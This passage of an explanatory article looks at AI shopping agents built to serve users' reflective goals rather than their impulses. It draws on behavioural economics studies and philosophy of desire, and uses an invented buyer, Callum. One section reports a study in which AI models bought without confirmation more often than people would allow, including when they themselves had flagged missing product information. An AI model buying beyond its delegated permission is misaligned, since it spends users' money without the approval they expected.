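# AI purchasing agents that steer consumers toward goals they endorse on reflection

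## What is a purchasing agent that follows a person's considered goals?

A purchasing agent is AI software that searches for, compares and can buy products on a person's behalf. Shopping agents in 2026 mainly work from requests. A user names a product or a need, and the agent looks for a good match at a good price. An agent could instead work from the user's considered goals, which are what that person wants after informed, calm reflection. Most of the time the two designs would buy the same things, since someone who needs printer ink would still need it on reflection. Their purchases would differ when a person buys out of compulsion, through inattention or because a seller has manipulated them. An agent built for considered goals would then try to steer the money toward those goals instead.

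Callum, an invented buyer, is saving for the deposit on a flat and wants to put aside £600 a month. In a typical week he orders takeaway four times, at around eleven at night. Each order costs £18, which comes to about £310 a month. He also bets on football. On a quiet Sunday afternoon, he would say that Friday's curry with his flatmate is worth the money but the other three orders mostly aren't. He would also say that a £10 bet on his own team is fun, but a £50 bet to win back a lost £10 isn't.

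At 11.20 on a Tuesday night, Callum asks for something hot, quick and under £20. An ordinary shopping agent compares restaurants by price, rating and delivery time, applies a voucher and shows him a basket to approve. If he asks for the best price on a £50 bet, it compares odds from several bookmakers and may find a free-bet offer. The agent gets him what he asked for at a low price, but it doesn't consider the flat because he didn't mention it.

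An agent that serves considered goals would start from Callum's Sunday view. When he asks for noodles on Tuesday, it might show him that this is his third order of the week and how it affects his deposit, then offer the dumplings it had added to Monday's grocery delivery for this situation. If he still wants the noodles, it orders them. On Friday it orders the curry without comment. It places the £10 bet, but for the £50 bet it follows whatever arrangement he agreed to beforehand, which could be to ask him a question, wait until morning or refuse outright.

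A product's category is little help in deciding whether buying it fits a person's considered goals. The same curry can be a good purchase one night and a regretted one on another. The agent therefore needs a standard, the rule or judgement by which it decides whether a purchase fits or conflicts with its user's considered goals. Most of the hard problems are about where that standard comes from and how far the agent may act on it while the user is asking for the opposite.

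### Why plans reverse at the moment of purchase

Callum's Tuesday order need not come from ignorance. He knows what the noodles cost. Economists often explain this kind of lapse by present bias: giving extra weight to what happens now, so that a person reverses their plans when the moment comes. A simple version ignores ordinary discounting and writes the value of an option as

U = u(now) + β × (sum of later utilities)

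Here u is utility, a number for how good or bad something is for the person, and β (beta) is a number between 0 and 1. At β = 1 there is no bias toward the present. The smaller β is, the less weight the person gives the future relative to the present.

Suppose the takeaway gives Callum a benefit of 10 while he eats it and a loss of 15 later, in savings and sleep, and that his β is 0.6. On Tuesday night the benefit is immediate, so β shrinks only the loss. The order is worth 10 − 0.6 × 15 = +1, and he places it. On Monday both the benefit and the loss were in the future, so β shrank both. The order was then worth 0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3, and he planned to cook. His tastes, his information and the price were the same on both days.

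The formula also shows which purchases are at risk. Call the immediate pleasure b and the later harm c. Ahead of time, Callum plans to abstain whenever b is less than c, but in the moment he gives in whenever b is more than β × c. He therefore breaks his plans only when b falls between β × c and c, which is between 9 and 15 when c is 15. He orders a curry with a b of 16 and stands by it afterwards, and he skips a kebab with a b of 8 even at midnight. An agent can't easily tell which purchases fall in this range, because a receipt shows the price of a meal but not b or c.

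The part of the cost that Callum leaves out is an internality, a cost that a person's choice imposes on their future self and that they neglect when choosing. (The word is modelled on "externality", a cost that falls on other people.) On Tuesday he counts 9 of the 15, so the internality is 6. Subtracting 6 from his apparent gain of +1 gives −5, the value of the order to someone with no present bias. But calling −5 the true value assumes that Callum's judgment on Monday is right and his judgment on Tuesday is wrong, which the formula cannot show.

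Sellers add to the problem with dark patterns, which are interface designs that push people into choices they did not intend or would not make if well informed. A betting app might, for example, fill in £50 as the stake and hide the button for withdrawing winnings. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that alters choices without removing options or changing prices much, as when Callum's agent lists the dumplings above the noodles. Nudges and dark patterns can both use defaults, ordering and wording, so an agent that controls what its user sees can produce either. A commitment device goes further than a nudge because it restricts or penalises one's own later choices by prior arrangement. For example, Callum might tell the agent on Sunday that it must refuse any bet above £10 for the next seven days, whatever he tells it in the meantime.

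### From comparison tools to guardian angels

For most of its history, shopping software has searched for and compared products, and a person has done the buying. Software has only recently begun to pay as well, and the change has not gone smoothly. OpenAI launched "Instant Checkout" in autumn 2025, but by March 2026 it had gone back to helping users find and compare products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

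The idea that such software might also protect buyers from their own mistakes has a separate origin. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) proposed "choice engines", AI tools that help consumers choose by making up for missing information and correcting biases. These tools could spare consumers internalities, the harms people's choices do to their future selves, in money, health, safety or time.

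Forethought, a research organisation, offers a more concrete design in *Design Sketches* (2026), which it published in January and labels a rough note. The note describes five tools for helping people make decisions they would endorse. These are content feeds that readers would still be glad of weeks later, personal tutors, quick briefings for anyone facing a decision, a Socratic coach for tricky personal situations, and a "guardian angel", which is the closest to Callum's case.

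A guardian angel runs continuously across the user's mail, chat, documents and phone. When the user is about to do something risky, wasteful, unkind or contrary to their stated values, it shows a short summary of the risk, a few questions a wise adviser might ask, and one-click alternatives such as deferring the action or asking someone else to review it. Its designers want it to serve what the user will endorse later rather than the impulse of the moment.

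Forethought divides the machinery into three parts:

- Context gathering, which takes in recent keystrokes and chats, calendar pressure and prior commitments, and keeps them on the user's own device where possible.
- Risk detectors, which are classifiers (programs that sort situations into types). Some look for common pitfalls, including financial, legal and interpersonal ones. Others look for signs of a "hot state" such as fatigue or hurry, in which the user may be badly placed to decide.
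- Graded intervention. Depending on severity, the system does nothing, shows a subtle visual cue, asks a gentle question or gives an explicit warning with detailed analysis. As an optional extra it can alert a trusted outside party. The user can ask for less problematic alternatives or argue the point with it.

Callum's situation on Tuesday would trigger both sorts of detector, because it is late, he is tired and he has a stated savings goal. The agent might give a faint cue about the noodles, but the full warning about a £50 bet minutes after a loss.

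The sketch leads with uses other than shopping. The first project it suggests is a plug-in that catches heated emails before they are sent, followed by tools for firms that want to avoid costly errors, including expensive financial trades. Its proposals for consumers concern large, occasional decisions, such as choosing a second-hand car or a place to live. They come under briefings, where the user has already decided to ask for help. Small, repeated purchases are harder in one respect, because the user hasn't asked for help and the agent must interrupt.

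Forethought thinks no part of the guardian angel is obviously out of reach, but expects building it to be at least a major software project, possibly with significant running costs. It sees reliability as the main obstacle, because people will switch off a system that annoys them. That seems right, and the problem is worse for purchases, because each false alarm over a Friday curry leaves the user less patient when the agent warns about the £50 bet. Forethought also expects that many people won't seek out such tools and that some will find them paternalistic, meaning that the tools influence or override people's choices for their own good. It suggests addressing this partly by presenting the product as a way to catch silly mistakes, not as an enhancement of human judgement.

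In the note, Forethought warns that these tools, which should inform people and help them act as they want to, have close relatives, "something like 'fallen angels'", that constrain or manipulate people's choices instead. For example, a detector that recognizes when Callum is tired and chasing a loss would be very valuable to a bookmaker, who could use it to manipulate him with few changes to the code. Commitment devices also constrain choices, but Callum asked for his ban on large bets. Whether a restrictive tool is a fallen angel must therefore depend on who imposed the restriction and whether the user can still get out of it.

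Forethought also concedes that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world, so an agent that faithfully serves its user's considered goals does not necessarily shop ethically.

### What agents can do in late 2026

The payment step returned on 13 November 2026, when OpenAI launched a wallet for its always-on agents, called dots, initially for US subscribers to its Pro plan. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real details. The payments company MoonPay had offered a looser arrangement in July. Fortune (2026) reported that users fill its wallet, PayBox, from a bank account or with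 cryptocurrency, and a Claude or ChatGPT agent can then follow plain-English instructions to spend the money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that some retailers admit outside agents, while Amazon blocks them.

Agents are still mediocre shoppers even when they only have to satisfy a request. In autumn 2026 the card company Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread preferences or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. Agents that miss such questions are some way from working out which takeaways their users regret.

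AI models also buy too readily. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) separates how well a product suits the user from how far the agent may go in buying it without asking, which shopping benchmarks tend to merge. Fifteen people each took on the role of a shopper with a given profile and chose the furthest step they would allow on the evidence shown: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. Most of their answers were "confirm first". The researchers then gave sixteen AI models the same kinds of case and told them that the user had delegated the purchase and did not want unnecessary interruptions. The models often went further than the people had allowed, buying items that suited the shopper poorly and buying when their own output had flagged that the relevant product information was missing.

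The line that participants drew in that experiment is blurry, because they were playing a role and agreed only weakly with one another. The direction of the error still matters, because considered goals add a third test to the two in the study. The noodles suit Callum's taste perfectly, and on Tuesday night he would readily give permission to buy them, but neither fact shows that he endorses the purchase on reflection.

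### How far people let them

The best-known figures on delegation come from an online survey of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries, which the consultancy Accenture ran in January 2026. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh et al., 2026) reports how many would give an AI agent each level of control, overall and by type of purchase. Recurring services are insurance, telecoms and utilities. The last column gives the range across four other types: groceries and similar supplies; takeaway, snacks and alcohol; lifestyle goods; and travel.

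| What the agent does | All consumers | Recurring services | Four other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out set tasks, such as reordering or returns | 74% | 78.9% | 68.8–74.4% |
| Chooses a product, which the user approves before payment | 32% | 36.1% | 29.5–30.8% |
| Chooses and buys by itself within set limits | 9% | 12.5% | 7.0–8.6% |

Other surveys give different numbers, mostly because their questions differ. Russell, in *Survey*, reports that the analytics company Contentsquare found 30% of shoppers willing to let an agent complete a purchase. Contentsquare's question does not rule out a final check by the user, which may explain why its figure is close to Accenture's 32% for purchases with approval and well above Accenture's 9%. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters of online adults in the US, UK and Canada are uncomfortable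 with an agent that pays autonomously, even with spending limits set in advance, though some of them would be happy to let an agent fill the basket.

Shoppers' behaviour supports this. The National Retail Federation, a US trade body, found that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI over the Black Friday weekend of 2026, according to LAist's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026). Very few let it pay. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) relays New York Times figures from the payment processor Stripe, which recorded $20 million of orders by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is around 0.05% of the $40 billion Stripe processed in total over the same days a year earlier. Agent spending is growing fast from that small base. *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports from Stripe's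 data that it was 95% higher on Black Friday than on the previous Friday, although some of that increase is due to Black Friday itself. A third of those shoppers were using an agent for the first time.

### The nearest thing on the market

The new payment products have a simpler aim than serving people's considered goals. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the wallet as a way of "helping people complete purchases", and MoonPay talks of closing the last step between finding a product and buying it. Retailers judge their own assistants by sales. According to Wahba, Walmart announced that users of its assistant, Sparky, spend 35% more per order than the average customer. The difference may reflect who chooses to use Sparky, but Walmart's decision to advertise it suggests that the company isn't trying to talk people out of purchases.

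Planned user controls come closest to such an agent. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that Visa and OpenAI announced in June that users would be able to set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements for their agents. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects people eventually to delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time period. If those controls arrive and are hard to undo on impulse, Callum could use them as a commitment device, blocking bookmakers and limiting takeaway to £20 a week. But a weekly cap would apply equally on a night when he worked late and has no food in the house and on a night when he is bored. The wallet's present safeguard, a fingerprint check, helps him even less because it only confirms that he is the buyer,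 which is also true when he buys on impulse.

Consumers may want agents that follow their considered goals. In the Accenture survey, 63% wanted agents to shop for their "idealized self", and Wright and colleagues quote a British participant who imagined a very healthy menu with no ultra-processed food. But the goals covered by the 63% figure include "upgrading more intentionally" as well as eating better and keeping to a budget, so some of these people want help to buy nicer things. People also answered the survey in a calm moment, without tempting food in front of them.

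## How much of their own spending do people reject on reflection?

Surveys about shopping for an idealized self don't show which actual purchases people would undo. Economists have come closer to measuring this by studying one product at a time. But they have mostly chosen products where they expected to find problems, such as sports bets, sugary drinks, social media and subscriptions, so their results can't be generalized to a whole household budget.

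### Measuring a purchase that never happened

The quantity of interest is the difference between what a person bought and what they would have bought without error. Nobody can observe the error-free purchases, so economists use observable substitutes, each of which requires an assumption.

- **Predictions against outcomes.** Researchers ask people what a purchase will cost or bring them, then record what happens. If Callum expects to break even on his football bets and loses £8 of every £100, he is paying a price he hasn't noticed. The method assumes that he reported his honest expectation and that he would bet less if he knew the truth.
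- **Chosen against ideal consumption.** Researchers ask people how much they would like to consume or, more convincingly, let them pay to change what they will do later. The method assumes that the choice made in advance is the right one.
- **Ordinary buyers against well-informed, self-controlled ones.** Imagine two households with the same income and ages, one of which includes a dietitian. If the dietitian's household buys five litres of cola a month and the other buys eight, the method counts three litres as error. It assumes that the two households have the same tastes. If people who never cared for cola are likelier to become dietitians, some of those three litres are a difference in taste.

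These comparisons also help separate three causes of unwanted spending. A buyer may believe something false about the product, know the facts but fail to stick to a plan, or not be thinking about the purchase at all. An agent needs to identify the cause because a warning that corrects a false belief won't help a buyer who already knows the facts.

### False beliefs: bettors who expect to break even

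In *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* (2025), the economists Brown, Grasley and Guido followed 444 frequent sports bettors in the United States through the spring of 2024. Participants linked their betting accounts to the study, so the researchers could see their actual bets. The median participant bet $153 a week, which is close to the top 5% of all sports bettors. In three monthly surveys, participants predicted how much they would win or lose for every $100 they bet over the next thirty days.

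On average, the bettors expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar. Even if that loss is seen as the price of entertainment, the average bettor did not expect to pay it. Errors varied widely, with 9% of participants too pessimistic and 10% overestimating their returns by more than 20 cents per dollar. Errors were largest among people who favoured parlays (accumulators, in Britain), which pay out only if several results all come in. They were overoptimistic by 18 cents per dollar more than those who placed few parlays.

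Boasting doesn't seem to explain the result, because paying people for accurate predictions did not change their answers. Rosy memories don't seem to explain it either, because participants slightly underestimated their past results and were too hopeful only about the future. Brown and colleagues suggest that people may attribute their losses to bad luck and their wins to skill.

This explains why showing people their true past returns, as some betting firms now do, did not reduce overoptimism. The half of participants who saw their returns adjusted their forecasts a little in the direction of the news, but the news wasn't bad on average. The most overoptimistic bettors did not correct themselves any more than the others. An agent that shows Callum a chart of last season's losses may therefore be telling him what he already knows. If he is like these bettors, his mistake is to think that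 next season will be different.

The same experiment measured self-control separately, using an offer called the Bet Less Bonus. Participants could earn $6 for every $10 they cut from their average daily betting over a month, or 2 cents for each dollar not bet. The researchers then found the fixed payment each person would accept instead.

The bonus is equivalent to a gift, averaging $27.75, combined with a charge of 2 cents on every dollar bet. That charge would cost the average participant $12.03, counting both the money and the bets given up. Someone content with their own future betting should therefore value the bonus at 27.75 − 12.03 = $15.72. Participants valued it at $17.58. The extra $1.86 is what they would pay to make their future selves bet less. They expected the bonus to cut their betting by $274, so

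self-control problem = 1.86 / 274 ≈ 0.7 cents per dollar bet

This test would miss people who don't foresee their own weakness. But such people should also underestimate how much they will bet, and these participants slightly overestimated it. Brown and colleagues therefore treat 0.7 cents as the full size of the self-control problem, about a tenth the size of overoptimism.

They use these estimates to work out a corrective tax, which would make bettors face the costs they overlook. For one person, the right tax per dollar is their overoptimism plus their self-control problem, which average 7.8 and 0.7 cents, or 8.5 cents in total. The best single rate is lower, at 4.97 cents, because heavy bettors are less mistaken than light ones and their larger bets carry more weight. In 2023, US taxes on sports betting averaged about 2 cents per dollar.

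Raising the tax to 4.97 cents would cut betting by around 30%. A flat tax also deters bettors who know the odds and leaves the most mistaken ones still betting too much, so this figure isn't the share of bets people would reject on reflection. A separate tax for each bettor, matched to their own errors, would bring a benefit of $11.50 per person per week, about twice the $5.70 from the flat tax. No government could run such a tax, but the larger benefit is a decent argument for a personal agent, which could treat Callum differently from his flatmate if it could find out how wrong each of them is.

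### Lack of self-control: phones and soft drinks

Social media takes up people's time more than their money, but researchers can measure its use by the minute and sell people tools to limit it. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. Some could also set daily limits on particular apps. A new limit took effect the next day, and the software blocked the app once its time was up.

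Participants were not paid to use the limits, but 89% of those who had the option did. Their social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks. That willingness to pay is better evidence than a complaint about screen time, because people who expect to choose well have no reason to pay for limits on themselves.

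Allcott and colleagues used a different treatment to test for habit. For three weeks, they paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use, and use fell by 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these people were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. So heavier use today makes heavier use later more likely. Combining the results of both treatments in an economic model, the researchers estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day.

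The voluntary limits removed less than half of that. Part of the reason may be that participants consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones, unlike the bettors, who forecast their own betting fairly well. People who don't expect a lapse won't ask for much protection against it. Even the 22-minute reduction depended on a survey that guided people through choosing limits to match their ideal use. The researchers expect that just offering the feature would have reduced use less, and similar tools already go unused on most phones.

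People again vary widely. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day to phone use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the initial survey, about 42% did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones. An agent that set the same limit for everyone would annoy people who had no problem and barely help those who had a serious one.

With sugary drinks, false beliefs are hard to separate from weak self-control. Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky studied both by measuring how consumption varies with people's nutrition knowledge and self-reported self-control. According to NBER's *Sin Taxes*, lower-income Americans drink more sugary drinks, know less about nutrition and are more likely to say that they drink more than they should. Brown and colleagues cite an estimate by Allcott and co-authors that the best tax on these drinks would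 bring gains of $2.4 billion to $6.8 billion, though this includes costs that drinkers impose on other people as well as on themselves.

Among the bettors, those with less education tended to be more overoptimistic. If errors do the most harm to people with less money and schooling, an agent sold as a premium subscription would tend to reach the buyers who need it least.

Telling a shopper how much sugar is in a bottle of iced tea may be enough if they don't already know. If they know and buy it anyway after resolving not to, they need an arrangement made in advance, such as leaving it out of the weekly order.

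### Inattention: paying for what nobody is using

Subscriptions produce unwanted spending without any temptation, because the money leaves the account each month unless the customer cancels. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) studies what happens when a bank card expires or is lost, to find out how many subscribers would stay if they had to decide. The seller's payments stop until the customer enters new details, so renewal takes an active choice.

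One study used data from a large US card network to track subscriptions to ten popular services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. A service lost about 2% of its original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% a month around the time their cards were replaced. Spending on the new cards quickly returned to nearly its old level, so people moving their subscriptions to another card is unlikely to be the main explanation.

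Einav and colleagues then built a simple model in which subscribers notice a subscription only in some months. In those months they keep the service if it is worth the price, and in other months it renews by default. The model fit the data best when subscribers had an 18% chance of noticing in any given month, or roughly one decision every five or six months. Compared with full attention, this inattention raised sellers' revenue by 87% on average, with a range from 14% to 230% across the ten services. At a service where the figure is 87%, about 47% of what subscribers pay is for months in which they would already have left if they had been paying attention.

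That share is probably somewhat too high. The model treats anyone who cancels as gone forever, but about a fifth of those who left for two months or more came back during the study period. It also takes the original subscribers as given, although some people would not have signed up if they had expected to forget.

The data cannot show whether people forgot or found cancelling too much trouble. A version of the model based on the trouble of switching fits nearly as well and gives an even larger effect on revenue, 120%. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the bigger factor, and mention a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. In *Discussion*, a set of slides on the paper, Strulov-Shlain stresses that the right remedy depends on the reason, because reminders help people who forget and easier cancellation helps people put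 off by the effort.

That is a real difficulty for a regulator but a small one for an agent, which could ask Callum whether he still wants the language course he stopped opening in March and, if not, fill in the cancellation form. Even a crude prompt would help. In the inattention model, forcing a decision every six months removes 45% of the extra revenue. Forgotten subscriptions look like the safest place for an agent to start, because the buyer's current request doesn't conflict with an earlier plan and the agent can find out what they want by asking once.

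Gym contracts are less simple because all three causes can combine in one. A man joins in January because he wrongly expects to go three times a week. In February he gives in to the temptation to stay at home, and by April he has stopped thinking about the fee. Harford (2023), in *Netflix and bill*, notes that many people pay for gym memberships they don't use and asks what else they pay for but don't use. The evidence goes back to a 2006 study by Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, which found, according to Einav and colleagues, that gym members on automatically renewing contracts were slow to cancel. DellaVigna and Malmendier had already argued in 2004 that firms may use automatic renewal and charges that fall late in a contract to profit from customers who are overconfident about their self-control.

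An agent that cancels the unused membership has dealt with the man's inattention, but it may also have given up on his goal of getting fit. It can't tell from the payment record whether he would rather have the money or a booked class on Thursday evening.

### Products that users wish did not exist

Some unwanted consumption involves no mistake. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes products that people feel pressed to use because others do, even though they would prefer that the products didn't exist. Its experiment, with more than 1,000 US college students, used real offers of money.

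Students first stated how much they would need to be paid to switch off their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. TikTok users asked for $55 on average and Instagram users for $47. By the usual standard of economics, both products are therefore valuable to their users. The researchers next asked about switching off the accounts of all participating students on the same campus, including their own. The average TikTok user was willing to pay $24 for this, and the average Instagram user $6.

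The two answers differ because they compare using the app with different alternatives. Write u(1, X) for a person's well-being when they use the product along with a share X of other people, and u(0, X) for their well-being when those others use it and they don't. Set well-being without the product, u(0, 0), at zero. Then

value of using it = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of its existence = u(1, X)

For TikTok, the first is +$55 and the second is −$24, so u(0, X), the value of being the one person left out, is about −$79 for four weeks. Fear of missing out was also the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished didn't exist. As a check, the researchers asked about map apps, which people don't use to keep up with friends, and only 5% of respondents wanted a world without them.

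The students chose to take part, and many who began the survey dropped out before this stage, so the dollar figures may not hold for users in general. Respondents to the Instagram survey also put the chance that the campus-wide shutdown would go ahead at only about 45% on average. In the full paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn and colleagues report that those who thought the shutdown more likely were keener to be rid of the platform, which suggests that doubt about the shutdown lowered the estimates.

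Ordinary shopping may involve similar traps, though the evidence is weaker because it comes from hypothetical questions. In a 2023 draft of the same paper, Bursztyn and colleagues found that 44% of people who had bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex for themselves would prefer a world without such brands. Among iPhone owners, 91% would rather Apple released a new model every other year than every year.

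An agent could easily misread such answers. Suppose a student sincerely tells it that she wishes TikTok had never existed, and it closes her account. If she is like the average user in the experiment, she loses something worth $55 to her over the next month. She wanted everyone to leave, but an agent that controls only her account can't arrange that. It could help her join a group that agrees to quit together. Otherwise, the best it can do may be to leave her account open.

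### Why regret is weak evidence

The studies of bettors and phone users rely on what people said before they made their choices, which is sensible because regret afterwards mixes up bad decisions with bad luck. Callum will feel worse about a £10 bet that lost than about one that won, even if both had the same odds and he enjoyed both matches. An agent that learned from his complaints would conclude that he endorses the bets he won. It would do better to ask him before kick-off whether a £10 bet is worth an expected loss of 75p, which is roughly the rate at which bettors lost money in the American study.

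People also tend to say what they think they ought to say, and it is more respectable to want less time on one's phone than more. There is a hint of this in the betting experiment. The Bet Less Bonus cut betting by 34%, about twice the drop that participants predicted if the odds got worse by the same 2 cents. Answers to a later survey suggest that a substantial minority responded to the offer partly for reasons other than the money. Brown and colleagues think the offer's wording may have contributed, because it made clear that people were meant to bet less. They therefore used the smaller, predicted response to calculate their tax. A purchasing agent that asked about goals on a screen headed "your better self" would encourage the same kind of answer and then record it as a preference.

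Paying people to reveal what they want reduces this problem, and the sums involved are often modest. Allcott and colleagues roughly calculate that self-control problems on social media cost each user $4.62 over three weeks, or about 28 cents per excess hour at 48 excess minutes a day. The loss per hour is small because the extra time is worth only a little less to people than what they give up for it. So 31% of use can be excessive while the harm is a much smaller fraction of what social media is worth to its users. Paying people to cut their use also had a modest effect on well-being, raising an overall index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration. The limits had no statistically clear effect on the index. Neither the payments nor the limits made people significantly happier or more satisfied with their lives, although the changes lasted only a few weeks.

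Many risky or unhealthy purchases are fun, and the people who make them know it. In the betting study, 81% of participants said that betting made watching sport more enjoyable, while only 2% said that they bet because they couldn't stop. Brown and colleagues asked what payment people would accept to give up betting on their tracked apps for thirty days. On average, the answers implied that people valued the enjoyment of betting more than what they lost through overoptimism. A complete ban would therefore probably leave these bettors worse off, even though they misjudge the price by 7.5 cents in the dollar. The sample was better educated and showed fewer signs of problem gambling than weekly bettors overall, so the result could be different for people with serious gambling problems. For someone like Callum, an agent that blocked every bet would save him money but take away something he endorses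 on reflection.

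## What does it mean to endorse a purchase on reflection?

The definition of considered goals doesn't say when Callum should reflect or how much he needs to know. He could judge a bet the day before, when he places it or the next morning, and if he were better informed he might disagree with all three judgements. The agent doesn't have to choose between these judgements when they match, but they tend to differ on the purchases where he most needs help.

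### One bet, four verdicts

On Monday evening Callum loses £10 on his own team. At eleven o'clock he wants to put £50 on a match in Brazil to win the money back. Suppose the bet has an even chance of winning, and that it leaves him £42.50 up if it wins and £50 down if it loses. His average result is

0.5 × £42.50 − 0.5 × £50 = −£3.75

That is 7.5% of the stake, the same share that the American bettors in the previous section lost. Suppose also that the excitement of the match is worth £5 to him.

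| When he judges | What he considers | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, the day before | He expects to break even, as those bettors did on average, but he dislikes chasing losses | Don't bet |
| Monday, 11 p.m. | He expects to break even, wants the excitement and wants his £10 back | Bet |
| Tuesday morning | He knows the result | Glad if he won, sorry if he lost |
| Any time, knowing the true odds | He gets £5 of excitement for £3.75 | Bet, but only just |

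The last verdict changes if Callum tends to chase his losses. Suppose that half the time he loses a £50 bet, he then places a £100 bet that he doesn't enjoy at all. At the same odds, the second bet costs him £7.50 on average, and he places it a quarter of the time, so it adds £1.88 to the average cost of the first. The £50 bet is then worth £5 − £3.75 − £1.88 = −£0.63, and an informed Callum would turn it down. An agent that had the odds but no information about his habits would have approved it.

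Callum's verdict on Tuesday is the easiest to set aside, because it mostly depends on whether he won. But it is useful when it goes against the result. If he wins £42.50 and still wishes he hadn't bet, he has learned something about the evening itself. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to choose among the other three verdicts.

### Wanting a desire to win

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that being a person means being able to have desires about your own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as place a bet. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or be rid of, a first-order one. Frankfurt cared most about cases where someone wants a particular desire to move them to act. He compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and fights it but always gives in, while the other never asks whether he wants it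 to move him. Only the first takes the drug against his will, because he has sided with his desire to abstain.

By this test, Callum endorses a purchase if he wants to act on the desire behind it. He is content with a £10 bet on his team because he is glad to act on loyalty, and unhappy about £50 on strangers in Brazil because he doesn't want to act on the urge to undo a loss. The test can also be applied using only what he wants on Monday night. If he already wishes he could leave the bet alone as he types in the stake, an agent that delays it is helping him do what he wishes. But if he wholeheartedly wants to chase the £10 at eleven o'clock, the conflict is between what he wants on Monday and what he wants on Sunday, and Frankfurt's test gives no way to choose between them.

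Gary Watson raised a more basic objection in 1975, that a second-order desire is still only a desire and so has no special authority over the desires it conflicts with. Callum could want to be rid of his urge to chase losses and also wish he were less prim about it. Frankfurt had anticipated this, arguing that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by identifying decisively with one desire, which leaves no further question to ask. Watson found this arbitrary. He argued that if a decisive commitment settles the conflict, it could attach directly to a course of action, and higher-order desires are unnecessary.

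Watson proposed looking at what a person values instead. A person's values are the aims and principles they would describe, when calm and honest with themselves, as part of a good and defensible life. People deciding what to do usually ask what is worth doing, and rarely which of their desires should win. Callum could defend wanting a flat, his friends and some fun on match days, but he would struggle to defend chasing a tenner at eleven at night.

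Watson also noticed that while a strong desire lasts, it can change what a person sincerely says is good. An agent that asks Callum at eleven whether the bet fits his values may therefore get an honest yes that he would take back by breakfast. But Watson's appeal to a "cool moment" defines Callum's values as what he would say on Sunday, so it can't also be the reason for trusting his Sunday answer over his earlier one.

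### What a better-informed Callum would want

Informed-desire theories rely on the judgment of a knowledgeable Callum rather than a calm one. In the simplest version, something is good for a person if they would want it with full information and clear thinking. In the philosopher Peter Railton's version, it is good for them if their informed self would want their actual self, with all its weaknesses, to pursue it. A perfectly informed and disciplined Callum could place the £50 bet and stop there. But knowing that the real Callum may follow a loss with a £100 bet, he would advise him not to place the first one.

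"Full information" also has to leave out the score, while including the odds and Callum's habits. If it included the score, all winning bets and no losing ones would count as endorsed under the theory, which is Tuesday's verdict again.

In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) define considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. A designer could start from this definition. They apply it to social media, where many users complain about the outrage in their feeds and still click on it.

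The first two conditions help considerably with the bet. An agent can tell Callum that a £50 bet on this match loses £3.75 on average, while a £5 bet loses about 38p and makes the match nearly as exciting. He might choose the smaller bet on either day. The third condition is circular. Self-control means sticking to a plan despite temptation, so asking what Callum would do with enough of it assumes that his plan is the choice to respect.

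### Two answers from economics

Economists traditionally inferred what people want from what they choose. In *How are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), Beshears, Choi and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They list five circumstances in which the two are more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose effects are spread over time.

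Callum's bet meets at least one of these conditions and perhaps three. He gets the thrill now and feels the loss to his deposit later. A free-bet offer would add marketing, and an accumulator would add complexity. Inexperience and passive choice don't apply, since he has bet plenty of times and is choosing actively. The list is a good guide to when an agent should be suspicious of a choice. Beshears and colleagues also discuss six ways of identifying normative preferences, which belong with the question of how an agent learns. But the phrase "actual interests" doesn't specify what Callum's interests are, and a reason to doubt Monday's choice isn't proof that Sunday's is correct.

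Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid judging what lies behind a choice. They divide each decision into the available options and the "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect the choice but that an outsider judging the person's welfare treats as irrelevant. Examples are the time of choosing, the default and the way the options are labelled. Their rule is then roughly

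x is better than y for a person if, whenever x is available, they never choose y

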